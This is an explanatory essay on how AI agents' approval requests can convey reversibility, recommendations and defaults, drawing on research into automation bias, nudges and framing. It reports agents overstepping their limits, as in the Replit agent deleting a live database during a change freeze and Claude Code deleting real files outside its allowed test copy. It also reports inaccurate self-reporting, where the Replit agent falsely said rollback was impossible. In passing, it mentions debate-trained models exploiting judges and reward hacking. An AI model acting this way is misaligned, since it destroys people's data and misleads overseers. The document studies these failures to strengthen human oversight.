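The project calls these labels hints because nothing guarantees that they are true. A server could mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Under the standard, client software, the program through which a person uses the agent, is therefore supposed to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even accurate hints describe a tool in general, not a particular use of it, and the same tool could delete a temporary file or the last copy of a year's records. When the project published its post in March 2026, no client displayed the hints in its approval prompts.

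An approver also can't tell from the label "destructive" whether an action can be undone. A developer could honestly label an email tool non-destructive because sending a message deletes nothing, but nobody can recall the message once someone reads it. Moving a file to a trash folder for 30 days may count as destructive, but anyone can reverse it in that time.

Several research groups have published finer scales. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and suggest a policy for each:

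| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

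*CASEL* (2026) sorts actions into four similar groups and allows approval requests for those that are irreversible or that the agent can only compensate for. It estimates impact separately, which is sensible because impact and reversibility differ. Taking a shop's website offline for an hour is easy to reverse but may cost the shop a lot of money, while sending an email with a typo is irreversible but harmless. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) draws on an earlier scheme that also sorted phone agents' actions by impact and reversibility, and turns related ideas into categories for which users can write standing rules.

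*POLAR* (2026) scores each action by how it could be reversed. An action that can be fully undone gets the full score, and one that can only be compensated for gets a lower score. If an action can be reversed only under a certain condition, such as before a deadline, its score falls to zero once the condition no longer holds. A fixed label can't reflect that change. For example, an order might be free to cancel only until the warehouse ships it, so a request that labels it reversible could be wrong an hour later.

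The quality of the labels is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi compared the classes implied by the MCP hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118, and for 61 of these the difference determined whether an agent would have to ask for approval. But the draft labels may be no better than the hints. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts.

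The same action can have different effects in different circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to unsaved text when an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. No single label for "close tab" would be right in all these cases. Labels are useful for deciding when an agent must ask, but the request has to answer the five questions for the specific action.

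Better tools can make more of an agent's actions reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that better planning cannot make an action the agent has already taken easier to reverse. Only changes to the tools or the workflow can do that, for example by making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until last. If the approver keeps receiving requests to delete things permanently, the company could give the agent a tool that moves them to a trash folder.

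### How often agents take irreversible actions

Irreversible actions appear to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool uses by agents built on the company's models and found that 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

That still amounts to roughly 8,000 actions in the sample. If they were spread evenly, a 100-step task would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, with none in most tasks and several in some.

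The 0.8% is also a rough figure. Claude classified each action without seeing the steps around it. Anthropic could not separate tests from real work, and it studied only its own customers, nearly half of whose tool use was in software engineering.

The share may have grown since then, because agents increasingly use tools that change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates from downloads that MCP tools that act on the world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads don't show how often agents called each tool.

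Most mistakes by coding agents do no permanent damage. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the result was wasted effort or lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. However, an AI model rated the severity, and its ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of a test sample.

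*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents involving AI agents, 72 of which caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72, so protection against hackers would not have prevented most of them. A company whose agents send hundreds of requests could reasonably reserve the most detailed ones for the small group of actions that can destroy data.

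### How approvers weigh reversibility and scope

Approvers already think about reversibility, but current prompts do little to help them. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, conducted between June and August 2026, and a subsequent survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the permissions questions.

| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
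| More likely to allow an action in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to allow access with a clearly limited scope | 81.3% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less likely to allow file deletion | 69.2% |
| Would never allow full administrator access | 56.1% |
| Would never allow deletion | 23.4% |

The survey has no figure for reversibility, so the evidence comes from the interviews. One practitioner asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. They also rely on backups and on Git, which records earlier versions of code, to recover from mistakes. The researchers concluded that people consider both the type of action and whether they can undo it.

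Approvers may use an action's scope to judge whether it can be undone, because scope is easier to see. They might approve deleting one file that turns out to be the only copy of a signed contract, or be alarmed by a change to 400 files that a single command could reverse. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether and how someone can undo the action, and that actions which are hard to recover from carry stronger warnings or need a second confirmation. They did not test these changes, and their participants were volunteers describing their own habits.

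### Checking a claim about recovery

An agent can be wrong about what can be undone. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin asked about recovery. According to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback did work.

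Checking Replit's documentation would have exposed the mistake, because it described rollback as covering "any database changes", as The Stack points out. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. Replit's chief executive announced improvements to the rollback system and automatic separation of test and live databases.

The agent was too pessimistic. After an accident, that mistake can be disastrous because people may give up while recovery is still possible. In an approval request, wrongly saying that an action can be undone is usually worse. Suppose the snapshots can be recovered for $1,000, but the agent reports that deletion is permanent. The approver archives them for $90 when deletion would have had an expected cost of $20, so the mistake costs $70. If deletion is permanent but the agent reports that recovery costs $1,000, the approver deletes the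 snapshots at an expected cost of $8,000 instead of archiving them for $90, so the mistake costs $7,910. An agent should therefore describe an action as permanent until someone has evidence that it isn't.

Several checks can provide that evidence, and each one catches mistakes that the one before it would miss:

1. Read the documentation to see whether the recovery feature covers this kind of data, and for how long.
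2. Read the settings on the system itself, since the company may have shortened the recovery period or switched it off.
3. Create a throwaway item of the same kind, delete it and recover it. Compare the result with the original and record how long the recovery took.
4. Confirm that any backup is a separate copy, and find out who can restore it and who can delete it.

The last check would have helped in another incident Cross describes. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions allowed it to modify only a test copy. A directory junction, a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another, had caused it to misjudge where the folder ended.

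A company should run the recovery test on a schedule so that it discovers empty backups before an emergency, such as a disk about to fill up. The request can then include the date and result of the latest test, taken from a system record. If nobody has run one, the request should label the recovery "untested".

For the original running case, where archiving costs a flat $90, this part of the request could look like this at noon:

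| | Archive the snapshots | Delete the snapshots | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes back | All 12 snapshots | Nothing | The database, but not the orders missed during the outage |
| Who can restore it | A database administrator | Nobody | A database administrator |
| How fast | About 4 hours | Never | About an hour after someone frees space |
| At what cost | $90 | Not applicable | Included in the $20,000 |
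| Until when | As long as the company keeps the archive | Not applicable | At any time |
| Basis | An administrator restored an archived snapshot last month | The storage settings show no recovery period, and a deleted test snapshot was gone at once | The record of the last outage |

Archiving ends with the agent deleting the original snapshots from the volume, which is as permanent as the deletion the approver would be refusing. If the basis for archiving were "untested", the approver could require the agent to restore one snapshot from the archive and compare it with the original before deleting any originals.

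## Whether to recommend an option

In the running case, the approver can work out from the table of options and the risk estimate that archiving is the best choice at noon. The agent can do the same calculation and put the answer in the request. Whether the agent should recommend an option depends on how people use advice, especially when the advice is wrong.

If a request names one action and ends with an approve button, the agent has in effect recommended that action. When a request lists several options, the agent can recommend one, set out the evidence for and against each, or ask the approver to choose before it shows its own preference.

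### What a recommendation could add or distort

A recommendation could save time, but perhaps only for people who skip the evidence. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. People who saw only a program's estimate took 41 seconds per stranger, the same as people with no help. Those who saw only the evidence for and against took 56 seconds, and those who saw both the estimate and the evidence took 57.

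A recommendation can also pass on what the agent may have learned from thousands of lines of logs that the approver will never open. It also gives the approver a definite claim to test. For example, if the agent recommends archiving the snapshots because the job will finish by 4 p.m., the approver can check that finish time.

The main danger of recommending an option is automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error it can lead to: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. An approver could make both at once by approving a deletion because the agent recommended it, and overlooking last night's snapshot in the list of items to delete because the recommendation didn't mention it.

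A wrong recommendation can make people much less likely to choose correctly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. On the meals it got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, but people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation found it only 8% of the time. Across all the meals, however, the suggestions raised accuracy from 42% to 56%.

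Part of the harm may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

The agent is also badly placed to judge its own plan. If it has misread an instruction, its recommendation will depend on the same misreading but may still be persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Khan and colleagues in which AI advisers argued for answers researchers had assigned them, whether right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

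Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on human approval can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct. Later results suggest that the training method matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the trainers wanted). In the other, it improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If a company trains its agent on data from approval requests, it should reward the agent for how its actions turned out, because rewarding approvals would teach it to write persuasive requests.

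### What people add to an AI's decision

The broadest evidence on advice comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with an AI ahead of about 74% of people without one. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone.

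The same researchers found a similar pattern for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with an AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone.

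In the 2024 analysis, whether the combination did better or worse depended mostly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experimenter who gave people an AI that was 73% accurate at two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
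|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

This matters for approval requests because an approver who knows less than the agent could make its decisions worse. But approvers may know things the agent cannot find out, such as that a colleague raised a storage limit yesterday. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone, and concluded that knowledge the chatbot lacked had probably contributed to the result.

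A recommendation should therefore direct the approver to the facts that they are most likely to know and the agent is unlikely to know. The 2026 analysis gives this some support, because gains were larger in experiments where people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution, however, that this comparison can't establish the cause. In an approval request, the agent could do the arithmetic and leave the approver to check the facts behind it.

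### Whether reasons help people catch bad advice

If an agent has to explain its recommendation, a bad reason might alert the approver to bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this idea with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Working alone, they were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time.

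Adding an explanation brought no further improvement. With explanations, people were right 88% of the time on the beer reviews. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations seemed to help people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to see.

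In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people check advice when checking takes much less effort than doing the task themselves. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using a simulated AI that suggested the exit from a maze. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

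Highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the small and medium mazes, but it reduced how often they did so in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. A written list of turns didn't help, because following it took too much effort. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for correct answers.

The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues seem to conflict on explanations. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. However, the AI performed much better than people on the decision tasks in the 2026 analysis, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores. The larger gains therefore don't show that explanations help people catch mistakes.

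An agent should give a reason that the approver can easily check, such as "Archiving should finish by 4 p.m., and the volume fills at 6," rather than one with nothing to check, such as "Archiving is the more prudent course." The approver can compare the two times in the first example with the system record.

### Asking for the approver's judgment first

Designers can try to prevent anchoring by adding steps that make people think before they accept an answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. In medicine, examples include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in the meal experiment. One group chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. A second group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third had to click a button to see it.

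The three versions had similar effects, so the researchers pooled them. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 48% of the time, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, up from 8% but still well below the 49% people achieved alone.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% compared with 56%. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept both good and bad advice.

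People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, they didn't like or trust these designs significantly less, but people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its request screen by asking approvers which they preferred could therefore choose a worse one.

Experts may discount advice too heavily when it comes after they have made their own judgment. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged an image before seeing an AI's advice made less use of that advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

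In the running case, the request could show the table of options, record the approver's choice and then reveal the agent's. If they differ, the approver has a specific disagreement to investigate. This adds a step to every request, so it makes most sense for rare decisions with serious consequences.

### Evidence without a verdict

An agent can also help without recommending anything. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed evaluative AI, a design in which the system gives evidence for and against each option and the person decides which options to examine.

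Le and colleagues tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a program's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction. The program was wrong about half of the houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for every price, no prediction |
|---|---|---|
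| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Agreed with the program when it was right | 82% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Withholding the prediction reduced agreement by about 21 percentage points when the program was wrong and by about 7 when it was right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose approvers reacted to an agent's recommendations in the same way, and both kinds of error cost the same. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Withholding them would pay if

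w × 20.6 > (1 − w) × 6.6,

which means that w would have to be above about 24%.

If a wrong approval does more harm than a needless refusal, withholding the recommendation becomes the better choice at a lower error rate. In the running case, where waiting is the only alternative to deletion, a wrong approval does 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Withholding is then better once more than about 1.7% of recommendations, or one in 60, are wrong. This calculation is only a rough guide, because people who rarely see wrong advice may behave differently from people who see it half the time.

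Kornowicz found no such benefit in the income experiment. One group could click to see the evidence for and against, but got no recommendation. Their estimates were the least accurate on average, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance. They took about 10 seconds longer per stranger than people who saw only a recommendation, and only 63% of them opened both sides of the evidence every time. In the house-price experiment, participants saw at least some of the evidence without clicking. This difference is another reason to put evidence in the request itself instead of behind a link.

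Evidence can mislead people even when it comes without a recommendation. For one house, the evidence pointed to the wrong price, and everyone who saw it chose that price.

### A recommendation with its strongest objection

The agent could instead recommend an option and add the best argument against it. Bansal and colleagues tested something similar in one version of their experiment, where people saw the AI's answer with evidence for both that answer and the next most likely one. These people were about as accurate as those who saw evidence only for the AI's answer.

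Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them question a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. These participants were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did worse than the chatbot alone, though for those who read both arguments that gap could also be due to chance. Reading both arguments did make people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. It also left people's stated probabilities further from the truth on average.

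Other researchers have compared debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers, with one-sided advice from a single AI:

| Experiment | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues, people judging claims about science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

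The COVID-19 result is easier to interpret because both groups began at almost the same level. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Those groups finished only 9 points apart, and with roughly 100 people or fewer in each, that gap could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues' comparison also put one-sided advice at a disadvantage, because their adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always believed an agent that was right nine times out of ten would be right much more often than the people who read these debates. Debate helps most when approvers have little reason to trust the adviser.

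The debates were also much longer than an approval request should be, with up to 600 words of argument. These experiments didn't test a recommendation with a single short objection, so the case for that design rests on analogy. However, such an objection takes little effort to add, and it gives the approver a reason to look for the kind of mistake the agent might have made.

An agent that writes the objection to its own recommendation may choose a weak one. Carro and colleagues used two copies of the same model and instructed each to defend a different answer. A company could similarly give a second copy of its model the system record and ask it for the best case against the recommendation. But both copies may miss the same problems, so the objection doesn't replace checking the facts.

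Debate is less promising when another AI makes the decision. In the same work, the effect on weaker models acting as judges ranged from a significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. A company that uses a model to screen requests shouldn't assume that adding an objection will help the model decide.

### Choosing a design

The experiments measured different tasks, so their percentages show the direction of an effect better than its size.

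| Design | When the advice was wrong | When it was right, or overall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | People accepted it 64% of the time (Buçinca and colleagues) or 74% (Le and colleagues) | People accepted right advice 82% of the time (Le and colleagues) | Little time, if people skip the evidence |
| Own judgment first, or another forcing step | People accepted it 48% of the time (Buçinca and colleagues) | No overall gain in accuracy | An extra step, and a more complex screen |
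| Evidence without a verdict | 53% agreement (Le and colleagues) | 76% agreement when the program was right | From no extra time to about 15 seconds per decision |
| Arguments for both sides | Higher accuracy (Recchia and colleagues) | No clear overall gain | More to read |

The first step in choosing a design is to ask whether the approver can judge the decision at all. If they know less about it than the agent does, and have no relevant facts that the agent lacks, a different layout won't help much. The company should send the request to someone who can judge it. After that, the choice depends on the stakes and the time available:

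- If someone can undo the action cheaply, put the recommendation first, with one reason that the approver can check.
- If a mistake would be serious but one option is clearly better, add the strongest objection and the fact that would overturn the recommendation. This also suits an approver who has only a few minutes.
- If a mistake would be serious and the options are close, or the choice depends on what the company values, give the evidence for each option without a verdict. The approver needs enough time and knowledge to weigh it.
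- If an expert has plenty of time and a mistake would be very costly, ask for their judgment before showing the agent's.

This rule is an extrapolation. Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online, and they judged things like meals, mazes and house prices. A company should test the rule on its own requests before relying on it.

### The recommendation for the running case

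At noon, a mistake could cost $400,000, but archiving is clearly better than the other options. The request should therefore include a recommendation with an objection, and leave all the buttons unselected:

| Part | Text the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Archive the 12 snapshots now. |
| Reason | Archiving costs $90 and should finish by about 4 p.m., two hours before the volume fills. Deleting the snapshots would cost $8,000 on average, because of the 2% chance of a legal hold. |
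| Strongest objection | There is probably no legal hold. If there isn't, the company will have spent $90 that it could have saved. |
| What would overturn this | The archive service being unavailable this afternoon. The agent can see that the service is running now, but can't see whether anyone has scheduled maintenance. |

The last row directs the approver to something they may know and the agent doesn't, and it needs to be something that would change the decision. Suppose there is a chance q that the archive job fails, and that the company would then delete the snapshots just before 6 p.m. Archiving first would cost $90 + q × $8,000 on average, compared with $8,000 for deleting them now, so archiving is cheaper unless q is above about 98.9%. The approver should change their mind if they know the service will be shut down, but not if they have only heard that it has been slow lately.

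Confirmation that no hold exists would save only $90, so it doesn't need a place in the recommendation.

At 3 p.m., archiving is no longer possible, and the evidence doesn't settle whether to delete or wait. The agent can still recommend calling the legal department, but it should leave the choice between deleting and waiting to the approver, and give the evidence for each:

| | Delete the snapshots | Let the volume fill |
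|---|---|---|
| For | At a 2% risk, this costs $12,000 less on average than an outage. | The snapshots stay where they are, so the company can still comply with a legal hold. |
| Against | The 2% comes from only 3 cases in 150, and the true risk could be as high as 5.7%. If there is a hold, deletion may be illegal. | The database will stop at about 6 p.m., at a cost of about $20,000. |
| What would settle it | The legal department confirms that there is no hold. | The legal department confirms that there is a hold. |

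## How defaults and wording sway the approver

The recommendation in the previous section left every button unselected. If "Delete" had been selected in advance, some approvers would have chosen it for that reason alone. This is the default effect, people's tendency to end up with whichever option applies if they do nothing. Wording can also change an answer through a framing effect, in which people choose differently because the same facts are described differently.

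### Three ways a default works

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways a default can influence people, building on earlier work by Dinner and colleagues.

Defaults sway approvers partly because keeping the default usually takes less work than changing it. If pressing Enter approves a request, for example, an approver who wants to refuse has to reach for the mouse.

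People can also read a default as advice. They assume that whoever designed the choice had a good reason for selecting that option, and the default influences them less if they distrust the designer. An approver who sees "Delete" already selected may not know whether the agent, the software company or their own employer selected it, but may still take it as a recommendation.

Finally, people may feel that the default is already theirs and judge the other options by what they would lose. A message like "Deletion is scheduled for 12:15. Cancel it?" presents the deletion as the existing plan, so canceling it can feel like losing the 480 GB of space it would free.

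Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 data sets covering 73,675 people. Each data set compared people's choices when they had to select an option themselves with their choices when it was already selected. Preselection increased the choice of that option by 0.68 standard deviations on average. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average increase was about 27 percentage points. But the effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 data sets, unclear in ten and negative in two.

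Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design seemed to rely on implied advice, the status quo and the effort of switching. Defaults worked better when they implied advice or looked like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that the ratings were rough and that effort hardly varied between the studies. Governments and companies vary it much more. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, but later required a notarised statement.

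### The dispute over nudges

A default is a kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves every option available. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 nudge studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults was higher, at 0.62.

The smaller studies in this collection tended to report larger effects, as would happen if researchers published their successes but not their failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data by averaging several models of this bias, giving the most weight to those that fit best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a 95% credible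 interval from 0 to 0.43. The evidence for that group was almost evenly balanced between some average effect and none.

Maier and colleagues say that some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the correction itself, which assumes that the true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that many nudges backfired and nobody published the results. The data would fit equally well if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions at all. One study in the collection found that cafeteria customers ate more when served larger portions, which has little to do with a preselected button.

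The 27-point average is still a poor predictor of the effect on any particular screen. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that trials run by two government nudge units found effects of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for trials in academic journals. Large field experiments on a specific design are a better guide to its effect.

### Defaults and professionals

In a randomised trial published in 2020, Montoy and colleagues tested how defaults affected clinicians' opioid prescriptions at two emergency departments in California. The electronic health record filled in the number of tablets on each discharge prescription, and clinicians could always type a different one. The researchers changed the default number at random between four-week periods. Across 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians, each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription (95%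 confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), so raising the default from 5 tablets to 15 would add about two.

The clinicians resisted most of the change, but not all of it, even though they were trained to make this decision and made it often. The number in the box gave them no information about the patient. An approver who rarely sees a storage request has less experience to draw on when resisting a default.

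The effects of other nudges aimed at clinicians vary more. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 37 studies of nudges that encouraged clinicians to talk with patients about what they wanted from treatment. The nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation by 4.17 on average, but the expected multiplier in a new setting ranged from 0.37 to 46.74. A hospital that copied one of these nudges could not be sure it would help.

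Time pressure seems to strengthen defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which a default had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. In the running case, a preselected button would probably sway an approver who opened the request at 1:55 more than one who opened it at noon.

### What consent dialogs show

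Websites ask for permission far more often than agents do, and researchers have run large experiments on how the design of those requests affects the answer. The stakes are lower than in most agent approval requests, and many visitors only want the notice to go away. But in both cases, a request for agreement interrupts someone who is busy with something else.

Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People consented more often when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, which most people accept without reading. Polite wording, and button labels that indicated the choice was voluntary, made consent less likely. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that users had learned to accept unavoidable dialogs and did the same with any dialog that looked like them. A request to destroy a year of records should therefore not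 share a template with a request to open a web page.

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), researchers showed nine versions of a cookie notice to more than 36,000 visitors to a German shopping website. Some versions listed the purposes of the cookies, or the companies that would receive data, with a box beside each. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% of visitors who had to tick the boxes themselves.

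Visitors also accepted more often when the option to accept was more prominent. In a version with a single "Accept" option and no way to decline, 39.2% of mobile visitors accepted when the option was a plain text link and 50.8% when it was a highlighted button. On desktop computers, the figures were 21.1% and 26.9%.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) found that appearance had much weaker effects. They recruited Americans to install a browser extension that replaced cookie banners on thousands of websites with one of six designs and carried out people's choices where it could. With a neutral banner, participants accepted all cookies 65% of the time on websites the researchers assigned and 61% of the time in their own browsing.

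| Change to the banner | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hide "reject all" behind a settings menu | Rejections fell by 17.8 percentage points on assigned websites and 9.4 in people's own browsing |
| Put "accept all" first | Acceptances rose by at most 3.8 points |
| Grey out the other options | Acceptances rose by less than 2 points |

The results of the two experiments can be reconciled. The German notice gave visitors only one thing to click, so highlighting it mainly affected whether they noticed it. Farronato and colleagues kept the other options on the screen in their colour test, so participants could find the one they wanted. They also varied effort, which fills the gap in the meta-analysis of defaults, and found that making people work to refuse had the largest effect of anything they tested.

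In an approval request, how easily the approver can refuse matters more than the colour of the refuse button. Every option should take one click from the same screen. If a tool shows "Approve" but hides "Refuse" under "More options", or requires a typed reason only for refusals, some people will approve requests they would otherwise have refused. Reasons are useful, but the approver can give one after the agent has stopped.

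Adding a refusal button does not always reduce approvals. On the German site, more visitors accepted cookies when the notice included a way to decline than when it had only a plain "Accept" link. In the follow-up survey, respondents commonly said they accepted because they believed the website would not work otherwise. Approvers may likewise approve a request because they think the agent can do nothing useful if they refuse.

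### The same outcomes in different words

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of framing in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes for dealing with a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

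The two pairs describe the same outcomes, yet 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to how people tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses.

The effect has been replicated, although it is smaller than it first appeared. *Many Labs*, a 2014 project that repeated well-known experiments in 36 samples around the world, found it at about half its original size. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger that put the average effect of framing on risky choices at 0.31 standard deviations, less than half their own figure for defaults.

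Part of the framing effect may come from what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. When David Mandel wrote "exactly 200" in a 2014 experiment, the effect disappeared. Other researchers have disputed this explanation, but stating both parts of every outcome is an easy precaution.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In 1982, McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, along with patients and business students, to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years but a risk of dying during treatment.

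| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survival wording, per 100 patients | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five | 100 live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five |
| Mortality wording, per 100 patients | 10 die during treatment, 32 have died after one year and 66 after five | None die during treatment, 23 have died after one year and 78 after five |
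| Physicians who chose it, survival wording | 84% | 16% |
| Physicians who chose it, mortality wording | 50% | 50% |

Any of the physicians could have converted one set of numbers into the other by subtracting from 100. A 2003 systematic review by Moxey and colleagues found that participants in later studies also tended to favour surgery when its outcomes were described in terms of survival, while the effect was less clear for drugs and vaccines.

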